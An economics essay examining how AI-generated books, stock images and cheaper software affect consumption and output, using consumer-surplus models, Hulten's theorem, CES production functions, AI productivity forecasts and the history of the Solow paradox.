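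Readers can ignore bad books, so they can benefit from having more good ones even if average quality falls. The 200 most-read new books in each category each month were no better where releases had grown fast, but the books ranked below them were. If a reader of crime novels runs out of bestsellers, the next few hundred titles are now a little better than they used to be.

To put a value on this, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay for a good minus what they paid. They used a standard model of how people choose between products, in which the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

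ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

Here δ is the appeal of each book, which Reimers and Waldfogel inferred from its use, and σ, between zero and one, measures how readily readers replace one book with another. The sum runs over all available books. A book that almost nobody reads has a very low δ and adds next to nothing, so even a large number of such books hardly changes the result. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the surplus from all new books with the surplus from only those without AI text. They found that AI books had raised the surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure would be 9.8 percent if readers found books less interchangeable (σ = 0.25 instead of 0.443) and 3.2 percent if readers found books more interchangeable (σ = 0.75).

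A gain of 7 percent is small next to a tripling of releases, and the estimate has changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, Reimers and Waldfogel put the long-run gain at between a quarter and a half. In the abstract of the most recent version, now titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they call the gain modest and give no percentage. Their calculation also assumes that none of the AI books would have existed without AI, which probably overstates the gain somewhat.

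The Conversable Economist blog post *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) adds that more choice among middling books is a modest gain, provided that readers can easily ignore the bad ones. If they have to read twenty pages of each book to find out whether it is bad, some of the benefit disappears.

Readers can gain even when authors lose. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues combined the full texts of 14,419 self-published genre novels with daily sales figures from a large publisher. Novels whose text was more than a quarter AI-generated made up 20 percent of the titles but only 12 percent of the sales. However, their share of sales has risen from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

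The study's sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it started nearly empty and was bound to grow. Between early 2023 and early 2026, quarterly revenue from the sampled books rose 8.9-fold, and the number of books selling at least one copy rose 19.2-fold. These increases don't show whether people bought more novels in total.

The comparison of revenue per book is more informative. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books released in 2023 and 2025 earned up to 90 days after release. Among novels with no AI text, average revenue fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 percent in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. Revenue for authors who didn't use AI fell most in genres where many titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, in which readers pay nothing extra for another book. These results fit the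 second outcome, in which new goods take sales from old ones, but they don't prove it, because genres differ in many other ways and tastes may have changed.

Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found no sign that AI had driven out established authors, who released more books after 2023. The two results are compatible because an author can publish more books and earn less from each.

### Images

The clearest growth in use comes from stock images, the ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses, bloggers and journalists license for their publications. In December 2022, one of the largest stock-image platforms began to accept AI-generated images as long as artists labelled them. It still banned AI images that showed real brands, because of copyright concerns. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this difference as a natural experiment. It treats 1,841 search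 keywords, such as "tennis ball", as separate small markets. In 395 of them, the keyword was a brand name and the ban kept AI images out. The estimated effect of AI is the change in the other markets minus the change in the branded ones over the same months.

In the newest results, from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the number of new images rose by 136 percent and total sales rose by 82 percent, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent. So for every 100 images the platform would otherwise have sold, it sold 182, about 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Roughly three-quarters of the AI sales were additional, and a quarter replaced sales of other images. The number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29 percent.

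Buyers bought more because they had more images to choose from and the images were better. They were not responding to a lower price, because the platform charges the same for every image and did not change its prices when AI arrived. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on earlier sales to predict how likely an image was to sell, and by that measure quality rose 10 percent. The expansion was greatest in small, specialised markets, where a buyer might previously have found nothing suitable. But many AI images resemble each other, which limits how much they add to the choice. Goldberg and Lam do not estimate buyers' total gain.

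The growth is real, but its size is uncertain. In the 2025 version of the study, total sales rose 39 percent, less than half the newer figure. Goldberg and Lam also could not see each sale. They saw only whether an image had sold at all by certain dates, which they consider a close substitute because most images sell at most once. They studied a single platform, so if some of the new buyers came from rival sites, sales in the whole market rose by less. Other firms may have stopped buying stock images and started generating their own, which would raise the use of images but lower sales.

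Goldberg and Lam's model may partly explain why extra supply raised sales here but not in the app stores. Buyers spend time searching, and if too many of the images they find are poor, some give up and the market shrinks. This platform had staff check every image for technical quality and originality, and it let buyers filter out AI images. Its customers are also businesses, which want a picture for a particular purpose and can use it as soon as they find it.

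The effect on existing artists has been similar on sites where people look at pictures for pleasure. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not mainly work with AI posted fewer pictures, and their work received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected because comics need a consistent style across pictures, which the AI of the time did poorly. Demirer and colleagues report that Zhou and Lee (2024) found effects on entry and engagement on another image-sharing site like those in the stock-image market.

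### Late discovery, small audiences and private software

These studies probably underestimate how much more people will use, partly because discovery takes time. The app-store data cover barely a year of coding agents and only the first three months of each app's life, and a developer may need several rounds of user complaints before an app is any good. AI books had a far larger share of sales in 2026 than in 2023, which partly supports this. The increase may also mean that better AI writes better books, in which case the early figures for apps could be misleading for the same reason.

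Counting users is also a poor guide to value. Suppose a scheduling program saves each of five veterinary clinics 100 hours of office work a year. At $30 an hour, that is worth $15,000 a year. A game that 10,000 people download and enjoy for an evening might be worth a dollar to each of them, or $10,000 in total. The game looks more successful in the app-store figures because the scheduling program has almost no users. However, there is no evidence that many of the little-used apps are this valuable, and a useful program for veterinary clinics would probably not depend on an app store to find customers.

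The most serious gap is software that never reaches a marketplace, such as a program that might be made in an afternoon for one shop's stockroom. More than half of US private software investment goes to programs that firms write themselves or commission, and AI may increase that share. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects software production to move towards highly individualised products, though this is her analysis of the field's direction rather than a measurement.

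There is hardly any direct evidence on this category, and no study seems to have counted how many internal programs firms run or how much they use them. The indirect evidence is mixed. Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in finished projects inside companies. METR's survey pointed to the extras that nobody would have bothered to build before AI. These are the kind of additional use that the second premise predicts, but they are probably worth little.

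### Attention and business software

Limited attention is probably the main reason people do not consume more entertainment when more of it is available. A three-minute song takes three minutes to hear whether it cost $10,000 or nothing to make. Doubling the number of songs does not give people more time to listen, so they benefit only if they find songs they like better. The same applies to novels, games and most apps people use in their free time.

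Much business software runs without anyone's attention. A firm can use one program to match invoices to payments overnight and another to check stock levels without the two competing for people's time. Some work software does take up time, such as messaging systems and data displays, and staff have to learn any program they use directly. But the hours in the day limit background programs much less. Studies of music and novels are therefore weak evidence about business software. The stock-image study is more relevant because firms buy the images to make something else, and sales rose in that case.

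A firm's demand for software depends on how many tasks it has for which a program is worth its price. Suppose a firm has five such tasks, and automating them would be worth $30,000, $18,000, $12,000, $7,000 and $4,000. When a program costs $10,000, the firm commissions three and spends $30,000. When the price halves to $5,000, it commissions four and spends $20,000. Its use of software rises by a third while its spending falls by a third, for an elasticity of about 0.4. If it had five more tasks worth $6,000 each, it would commission nine programs at the lower price and spend $45,000, and the elasticity would be about 1.6. The elasticity therefore depends on how many tasks are worth automating at the new price but not at the old one, and nobody has good data on that.

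The example also shows why a large increase in use can bring only a small gain. The firm had already automated the tasks that mattered most, so the fourth program is worth only $7,000 to it and costs $5,000, a net gain of $2,000. The firm saves much more, $15,000, on the three programs it would have bought anyway.

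## How much cheaper software can add to output

A whole economy gains from cheaper software in the same two ways as the firm in the last example. It saves money on programs it would have bought anyway, and it gets some extra ones. The saving depends on how much the economy spends on software. The gain from the extra programs depends on what they can achieve while everything else is as scarce as before, and this is where the third premise could fail.

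### A small saving times a small share

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that gives the effect of a small saving:

percentage rise in total output = cost share × percentage fall in cost

If software's cost share is 2 percent and it becomes 10 percent cheaper to make, total output rises by 0.2 percent.

The reasoning is the same as in case (a) of the economy of 1,000 workers. If software becomes 10 percent cheaper, 18 people can write the 20 programs, and the other two make goods worth 200 elsewhere, which is 0.2 percent of output.

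Firms might respond by buying more software, but if the price cut is small, the extra purchases hardly change the answer. Firms had already bought every program worth at least 100 to them, so any additional program is worth less than 100 and, at the new price of 90, brings a net gain of less than 10. With an elasticity of demand of one, firms buy about two more programs and gain about 5 on each, or 0.01 percent of output in total.

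The cost share in the theorem includes software that firms rent as an intermediate input. A baker who pays $10 less for accounting software frees resources for other production, just as one who pays $10 less for flour does. The gain is a one-off. If software gets 10 percent cheaper over five years, output ends up 0.2 percent higher, so growth is 0.04 percentage points a year faster during those years and then returns to its earlier rate.

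Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets, where prices match the cost of making one more unit. Software often sells for more than that, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. If a publisher charges $40, a customer who values the program at $30 goes without it. If lower development costs bring in a rival and the price drops to $25, that customer starts using the program, and the theorem leaves out most of the benefit.

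According to the earlier estimates, coding tools save at most about 6 percent on finished software for company teams and 19 percent for GitHub developers. If software makes up 2 percent of total output, a 6 percent saving would raise output by 0.12 percent, and a 19 percent saving would raise it by 0.38 percent.

### Large changes

Multiplying the saving by the share is accurate only for small changes, because the share shifts as the price falls. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes and shows that the effect on output then depends on the elasticities of substitution, the links between industries and the returns to scale.

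Oil is hard to replace with other inputs, so when it became scarce in the 1970s, buyers spent a growing share of their income on it and each further loss of supply reduced output more. Baqaee and Farhi found that such effects almost triple the estimated impact of the oil shocks on world output. The same mechanism works in reverse when an input becomes plentiful. If software cannot easily replace other inputs, spending on it shrinks as it gets cheaper, and each further price cut adds less to output.

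A standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, makes this exact. If the cost of software falls to a fraction p of its old level, and released workers find equally productive jobs, output is multiplied by

[1 − s + s × p^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where s is software's original cost share. (When σ is exactly one, the multiple is p^(−s).) The table uses a share of 2 percent.

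| Fall in the cost of software | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| 50% | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 90% | +1.8% | +2.8% | +4.7% | +8.8% |
| 99% | +2.0% | +3.7% | +9.6% | +39% |
| 100% (free) | +2.0% | +4.1% | unlimited | unlimited |

The first column shows the saving on software that firms would have used anyway, and the rest of each gain comes from extra use. The elasticity of substitution makes little difference to the gain until software is far cheaper than any study of coding tools has found. Beyond that point, the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the elasticity. The unlimited gains in the last row are absurd, which suggests that an elasticity of one or more cannot hold at every price, because a firm eventually runs out of things for software to do.

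When an input makes up a small share of costs, the elasticity of demand for it is nearly equal to σ. An elasticity of demand of 1.5, which would increase the number of programmers in the earlier example, therefore belongs in the last column. People who use the Jevons argument to predict more programming jobs are also assuming that software can easily replace other inputs.

### Unlimited free software

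The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think that σ is well below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask how much output would rise if the economy had unlimited software for all the tasks that software does now. They write output, Y, as a combination of the work that software does, S, and all other work, X:

Y^(−k) = a × S^(−k) + b × X^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

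The constants a and b measure how important each kind of work is. Because the powers are negative, more software makes its term smaller, and with unlimited software the term disappears. In a competitive market, that term's fraction of the sum equals software's cost share, s. The sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and converting it back into output gives

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

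When σ = 0.5, the terms add up like the hours in a job. If a job takes 100 hours and two of them go on software, eliminating those two hours lets a team finish 100 jobs in the time that 98 used to take. Output rises by about 2 percent, and better software can't raise it any further because the other 98 hours remain.

With a cost share of 2 percent, the gain is 0.7 percent if σ is 0.25, 2 percent if it is 0.5, and 6 percent if it is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, which gives a gain of 0.9 percent.

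They also consider automating a much larger part of the economy. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, which a person could do remotely at a computer. That work would then account for a third of GDP. If machines did all of it with unlimited productivity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by 18 percent for σ = 0.3 (the formula gives slightly under 19). Output would rise by half if σ were 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if σ were 0.75.

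These gains are smaller than the ones in the table above, where free software added at least 2 percent. The reason is that Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed. In the economy of 1,000 workers, the 980 people outside software would carry on as before and the 20 programmers would produce nothing. If the programmers take other jobs and are as productive as everyone else there, other output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), or another 2 percent. The full multiple is then

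(1/(1 − s)) × (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

The first factor is the contribution of released workers, covered in the fourth premise, and the second is the contribution of extra software, covered in the third. Together they come to 2.7, 4.1 and 8.4 percent for the three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti's expression for labour productivity when workers concentrate on fewer tasks has the same exponent, 1/(1 − σ).

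If displaced workers move to other jobs, the gain from cheaper software rises by about two percentage points. The effect is much larger for cognitive work. At σ = 0.3, automating a third of GDP raises output by 78 percent if the workers move, compared with 18 percent if they don't. The 78 percent is an upper limit that no real economy would reach soon, because it requires accountants and programmers to become nurses and electricians who are as good as the existing ones. The 18 percent is too low, since it assumes that displaced workers never produce anything again.

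### Is software's share only 2 percent?

Jones and Tonetti base the 2 percent on the publishing industries, which produced a little under 1.7 percent of US GDP in 2021. This is a poor measure of software because it includes newspapers and books and leaves out the programs that organisations write for themselves or commission from outside programmers.

The national accounts provide a better figure: US business and government invest $936 billion a year in software, about 3 percent of the roughly $31 trillion GDP. Private software investment alone is 2.5 percent of GDP.

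Even 3 percent is probably too low, because investment leaves out maintenance and short-term software subscriptions, and savings on either would also free resources. There is no official total for all this spending, so the next table includes a share of 6 percent, twice the investment figure, as a deliberately generous case. The first number in each cell is the gain from extra software alone, as Jones and Tonetti calculate it. The second adds the output of released workers, if they are as productive in their new jobs as everyone else.

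| Software's cost share | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% / 2.7% | 2.0% / 4.1% | 6.2% / 8.4% |
| 3% | 1.0% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 6.3% | 9.6% / 13.0% |
| 6% | 2.1% / 8.6% | 6.4% / 13.2% | 20.4% / 28.1% |

Correcting the share therefore raises the gain by half, or perhaps roughly triples it. But output would rise by any of these amounts only if software were free and unlimited. With a 3 percent share, the 6 and 19 percent savings from coding tools would raise GDP by 0.2 to 0.6 percent. At current US prices that is $56 billion to $177 billion a year, which is large for a change in one occupation's tools but less than a typical year's economic growth.

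### How easily can software replace other inputs?

The case for a low σ rests on two kinds of evidence. Economists have often estimated how easily capital as a whole can replace labour, and they almost always find an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' (2022) review of many studies, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021), and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025). Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms giving more tasks to machines, whereas σ describes production when the division of tasks between people and machines is fixed.

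These estimates average over buildings, vehicles and all other capital, so software could well be different. The elasticity of 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it describes how code and human effort combine in software production. A developer's need for colleagues to review changes is weak evidence about whether a hospital or a bank can use more finished software.

The second kind of evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. If σ is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that information technology's share of income in US private business rose from around 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The share fell even as computing became much more abundant. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the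 1970s.

This supports an elasticity below one, but not one as low as 0.3. Suppose computing has become 90 percent cheaper since 2000, relative to everything else. With σ = 0.3 and no new uses, computing's share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to 0.9 percent. A fall to 3.0 percent implies an elasticity of about 0.84. If the price fell by more than 90 percent, the implied elasticity is even closer to one. The rise in that share in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, does not fit a constant elasticity below one.

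Jones and Tonetti explain this with a model in which firms keep finding new tasks for computers. Each new task pushes the share up, while cheaper computing pushes it down, so the share can fall slowly or even rise when σ is low for any fixed set of tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the free-software calculation as a guide to the long run, because that calculation holds the set of tasks fixed. In their accounting of past growth, most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks.

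Software has behaved differently from computers. US businesses and government invested $159 billion in software in 1998, about 1.8 percent of GDP, compared with about 3 percent now. Over that time, software became cheaper relative to most other things. Its price index fell by 12 percent between 2017 and late 2025 alone, while prices in general rose. If nothing else had changed, a growing share of spending and a falling relative price would mean an elasticity above one.

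These figures don't establish an elasticity of 1.5, because the internet and smartphones created uses for software that would have appeared even at constant prices, and BEA has revised its methods since the 1990s. But they do suggest that 0.3 is too low over decades, when firms have time to reorganise and find new uses. That figure may be about right over a year or two, since a firm that gets cheaper software this month still has the same staff, buildings and procedures.

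### New products, research and other investment

A cost share measures what people buy now, so it leaves out products that do not exist yet. In 1990, spending on web search was zero, so multiplying a fall in its cost by its share of spending would have given an output gain of zero. Cheaper software could add more to output than the estimates in the tables if it makes new products possible.

Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as a better way to do an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti considered letting people invent new kinds of goods as well, but left this out because it made the model much more complicated and left many of its predictions unchanged. A computer game doesn't fit this approach as neatly as a tractor does. But the markets for apps and music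 show how easily people can make new digital products that almost nobody uses. Since some new products could be valuable, there is good reason to treat the calculated gains as incomplete, but this doesn't show how much is missing.

Cheaper software can also lead to other investment. If a warehouse adopts a better stock-control program and becomes more profitable, its owner may build a second warehouse. In standard growth theory, a permanent improvement in TFP eventually raises output by the improvement divided by labour's share of income, because firms keep investing until the return on capital falls back to normal. Labour's share of US private business income has averaged 0.65 since 1950 in Jones and Tonetti's data, so a gain of 0.6 percent would grow to about 0.9 percent. This takes years, and some of the extra output goes into replacing the larger stock of equipment as it wears out.

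Faster research could matter much more, because a lasting increase in the rate of discovery raises growth every year, while a new product raises output only once. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, make this distinction and leave research out of their estimate because its effect is hard to measure. They also point to laboratory testing as a weak link in research, since an AI system can propose several million new materials but people still have to test them.

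The second part of Jones and Tonetti's paper adds research to the model, so that automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. The model cannot describe an economy with infinite income, but it does show that even in this extreme case the explosion takes more than thirty years, because it cannot happen until machines have taken over the last weak links.

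Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this model misses what is new about AI. One objection is that Jones and Tonetti have a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once, while in practice a task that holds up production attracts money and inventors. This is plausible, but that incentive existed long before AI and has often not been enough to remove bottlenecks. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that slow-growing bottleneck sectors took up an increasing share of US spending and so reduced total TFP growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, even though firms could have profited from removing those bottlenecks throughout that period.

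Coey also proposes adding "digital labour" to the model as a third way of doing a task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Firms can add AI workers much faster than the human workforce grows, so this would relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's results. However, an AI system that can do an accountant's job changes which tasks are automated, rather than just making today's software cheaper. The relevant share is then closer to the third of GDP in the cognitive-work example than to 2 or 3 percent. The objection matters for estimating what cheaper software adds only if cheap software makes such AI workers possible.

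Another of Coey's objections applies to ordinary software. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better computer never makes a person better at a task. In practice it can. For example, a district nurse with a good route-planning program visits more patients in a day. The cost share captures part of this benefit, because firms already pay for such programs up to what they are worth. But if software improves people's work on the tasks that limit production, it stays useful as it becomes more plentiful, and the effective σ is higher than 0.3.

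Coey doubts that the model's parameters, which come from more than forty years of data from before modern AI, will stay the same when AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds up AI research in particular. Coey admits that proposing extensions is far easier than building them, and gives no alternative estimate. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the long-run forecasts, but they matter much less for the estimate for the next few years, because the savings over that period are modest and σ hardly affects the answer.

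### One formula, three totals

Forecasts for AI as a whole often multiply a share by a saving in the same way. The best-known example is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It calculates the total gain in TFP over ten years by multiplying four estimates: the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with, the fraction of those tasks where using AI would be profitable, the average saving on labour, and labour's share of the cost.

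Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. Merali (2025) did too, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, but left out profitability. The MIT Stone Center's web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows Acemoglu's figures beside Aghion and Bunel's and lets readers try their own inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 19.9% |
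| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | left out |
| Saving or productivity gain per task | 27% | 40% | 175% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's first two inputs mean that AI affects only 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years, a figure that Cunningham (2025) also lists among the predictions in *forecasts of AI growth extended*. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input: 3 times the exposure, 2.2 times the profitable share, 1.5 times the saving and a slightly higher labour share. No single choice is extreme, but multiplied together they make the total ten times as large as Acemoglu's.

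Aghion and Bunel take their higher exposure figure from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires, whereas Acemoglu's source looked at its tasks, and neither approach is clearly right. Their case on profitability is better. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at the costs of the time, and they point out that using it assumes those costs will not fall for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the same study's projections put the figure at about 50 percent after ten years. If they fall by 50 percent a year, it reaches about 80 percent.

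Aghion and Bunel's saving of 40 percent is harder to defend. It is the average of three experiments, including the web-server trial, which found a gain of 55.8 percent. Acemoglu left that trial out because the task was so narrow, and the evidence on finished software supports that choice. Replacing the 55.8 percent with the 19 percent saving per release lowers the average to 28 percent and Aghion and Bunel's total to 4.8 percent.

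Merali's much higher figure starts from an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some of them with one of 13 AI models. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, which measures speed because the pay per task was fixed. Each year of progress in the models also cut the time per task by 8 percent. Merali extended that trend for five years, to the middle of the decade he was forecasting, and estimated that AI would raise workers' productivity by 175 percent.

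But a productivity gain of 175 percent is a cost saving of 64 percent, because a worker who produces 2.75 times as much in the same hours does each task at 36 percent of the old cost. Using 64 percent as the saving, rather than an impossible 175 percent, lowers the result of Merali's formula from 19.9 percent to 7.2 percent. The lower figure counts only the saving on work that firms already wanted. The higher one counts all the extra work at the same value as the original work, as if demand for reports and data analysis had no limit. With an elasticity of substitution of one, the total is about 12 percent.

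The experiment's limits could make its estimate too high or too low. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and the increase in speed was small and statistically uncertain for tasks that required several steps with other programs. But Merali's participants used plain chatbots with little access to such programs, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that now do this kind of work.

Merali assumes that AI will be profitable in every exposed task because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wages. But firms also have to pay for checking the results and changing how they work. The share of tasks in which AI is profitable matters as much to the total as the size of the saving. If AI is profitable in half of the exposed tasks, the corrected total falls from 7.2 to 3.6 percent. If the share is 23 percent, as Acemoglu estimates, it falls to 1.7 percent.

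The timing is also uncertain. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption timetable based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. The MIT Stone Center also includes three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues (2026), with gains ranging from 0.7 to 13.4 percent over six years.

All these totals cover many kinds of office work, so most of the gain in them comes from outside software development. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) considers software engineering separately. The calculation for this channel uses software investment's 3 percent share of GDP in place of Acemoglu's exposed share, and the saving on finished software already reflects labour's share and the cost of the tools. Even if every developer achieved the 19 percent saving,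 the direct gain would be 0.6 percent, slightly less than Acemoglu's total for all uses of AI.

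## What happened when computing and software got cheaper before

Forecasts like these depend heavily on their inputs, so it is useful to check them against past experience. Computers and software have been getting cheaper for decades. If the third premise is right and extra use adds to production elsewhere, the growth figures from those decades should reflect it. They do, but unevenly. US productivity grew slowly for about twenty years while firms installed computers throughout their offices, then quickly for about ten years, and then slowly again.

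### How growth accounting credits software

Most of this evidence comes from growth accounting, which measures software's contribution to output growth in two places. The contribution from using software is software's share of income multiplied by the growth of software capital. The contribution from making software is the software-producing industries' share of output multiplied by their total factor productivity growth.

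Software's income share is what software capital earns for its owners in a year, as a fraction of all income. Nobody can observe it directly, because a firm pays no rent on programs it owns. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated it with the formula that BLS uses for other kinds of capital:

income share = (net return + depreciation + fall in price) × value of the capital ÷ total income

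Personal computers illustrate the formula. In 1997 capital in general earned a net return of about 4 percent. Personal computers depreciated by about 30 percent a year, and their price fell by 34 percent relative to other prices. A firm therefore had to earn about $68 a year from every $100 of computers to match the return on other capital. Capital that loses value so quickly accounts for a much larger share of income than of the capital stock.

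The table shows an average year between 1996 and 1999 for US private business outside farming. Software earned 2.4 percent of income and software capital grew by 13.1 percent, so it added 0.024 × 13.1, or 0.31 percentage points, to output growth. Hours worked grew by about 2.2 percent, so software capital per hour grew by about 10.9 percent and added 0.26 points to labour productivity growth.

| Source of growth, 1996–99 | Points of output growth per year | Points of labour productivity growth per year |
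|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Computer hardware | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Communication equipment | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| All other capital | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Hours worked | 1.51 | – |
| A more skilled workforce | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| TFP | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total | 4.90 | 2.66 |

Oliner and Sichel estimated TFP growth separately for computer makers and chipmakers, but not for software producers. Chipmakers' sales were worth 0.9 percent of business output and their TFP grew by 45 percent a year, which added 0.41 percentage points a year to overall TFP growth. Computer makers added another 0.22. Together, the two industries accounted for about 2 percent of output and half of all TFP growth. Oliner and Sichel inferred these rates from prices. If the price of chips falls sharply while the wages and materials that go into them cost the same as before, chipmakers must be making more chips per dollar of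 inputs.

Growth accounting assumes that every kind of capital earns the same net return. If a bank spends $50 million on a system that never works, the method still credits the software with a normal return, and the failure lowers measured TFP instead. A large contribution from software therefore shows that firms bought a lot of it, but not that the software worked.

### The Solow paradox

Robert Solow, who devised growth accounting, made the best-known remark about computers and growth. In *We’d better watch out*, an article for the *New York Times Book Review*, Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

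*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that US labour productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 percent a year after that, while TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. Triplett separates two questions that Solow's remark combines: why computers were adding so little, and why growth had slowed. He quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown had more to do with what was happening to science and invention and was not a computer problem at all.

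Computers made up about 2 percent of the capital stock or less and accounted for under 2 percent of the income from capital, so even very fast growth in computers added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth. Oliner and Sichel had found in earlier work that unusually high returns on computers would raise this to only 0.3 or 0.4 points. Labour productivity growth had fallen by 1.8 points, so no plausible return on computers could have offset the drop.

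Triplett also considers the complaint that people used ever more powerful computers to type letters no faster than before. Typing a letter takes hardware, software and a person, and the person is often the bottleneck. He uses this point to defend the official price indexes, since a buyer who leaves capacity unused has still bought it, but it is also an early description of a weak link. Industry data are consistent with it. Triplett cites Kevin Stiroh (1998), who found that industries using more computers raised their output per hour but not their TFP. They were replacing labour and other inputs with computers because computers had become cheap, and they gained roughly what they had paid for.

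Some economists argued that new technology was itself to blame for part of the slowdown. In a model by Hornstein and Krusell, people take time to learn to use new equipment, so a faster stream of new machines means that the average worker knows less about the machines in front of her. Measured productivity then falls for a while. Oliner and Sichel call explanations of this kind controversial, because the result depends heavily on how the model describes learning. (Other economists suspected that the statistics were missing real gains.)

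### The revival and its end

Eight years after Solow's remark, productivity growth picked up. Oliner and Sichel found that it rose from 1.61 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.66 percent in 1996–99. Greater use of information technology accounted for 0.46 points of that 1.05-point increase, and more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them accounted for another 0.26. Together, these made up about two-thirds of the increase.

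Very little of this acceleration came from software. Its contribution to labour productivity rose from 0.21 to 0.26 points, while that of hardware rose from 0.22 to 0.58. Software steadily contributed roughly a tenth of total growth throughout the decade, but the revival came mainly from computers, whose prices were falling much faster. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) reports that computer prices fell by 15 percent a year in 1990–95 and by nearly 28 percent a year in 1995–98.

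Jorgenson and Stiroh used a broader measure of output, which includes the services people get from their own homes and cars, and reached similar conclusions about the revival. They estimated that computers contributed 0.46 percentage points a year to growth in the late 1990s, and that software and communication equipment contributed another 0.30. TFP growth rose from 0.34 percent a year in 1973–95 to 0.99 percent in 1995–98.

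These findings differ from the claims of enthusiasts at the time about who gained. Much of the increase in TFP growth came from the industries that made computers and chips. Finance, insurance and other services were among the heaviest users of computers, but they bought them in place of other inputs and still had slow productivity growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that users gained anything beyond the return on the computers they bought, although output is hard to measure in these industries. Oliner and Sichel's figures are more consistent with such gains, since TFP outside computers and chips also grew faster and supplied 0.32 percentage points of the acceleration. But TFP is a residual, the growth left over after measured inputs are counted, so it cannot show whether computers contributed to that increase.

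The precision of all these numbers is misleading. Oliner and Sichel compare four estimates of what computer hardware added to output growth. Three of them cover 1996–98 and range from 0.82 percentage points a year (Karl Whelan) through 0.58 (their own) to 0.36 (an earlier figure from Jorgenson and Stiroh). The fourth, by Michael Kiley, is an average of −0.27 points a year for 1985–98. Whelan assumes that an old computer stays fully productive until its owner throws it out. Kiley assumes that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and in his model the disruption during the boom outweighs everything the existing computers produce. Oliner and Sichel object that this implies the disruption would largely disappear once the boom ended, whereas computer systems need constant upkeep. The objection is a good one, but growth accounting can't settle it because it rests on a judgement about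 how firms work.

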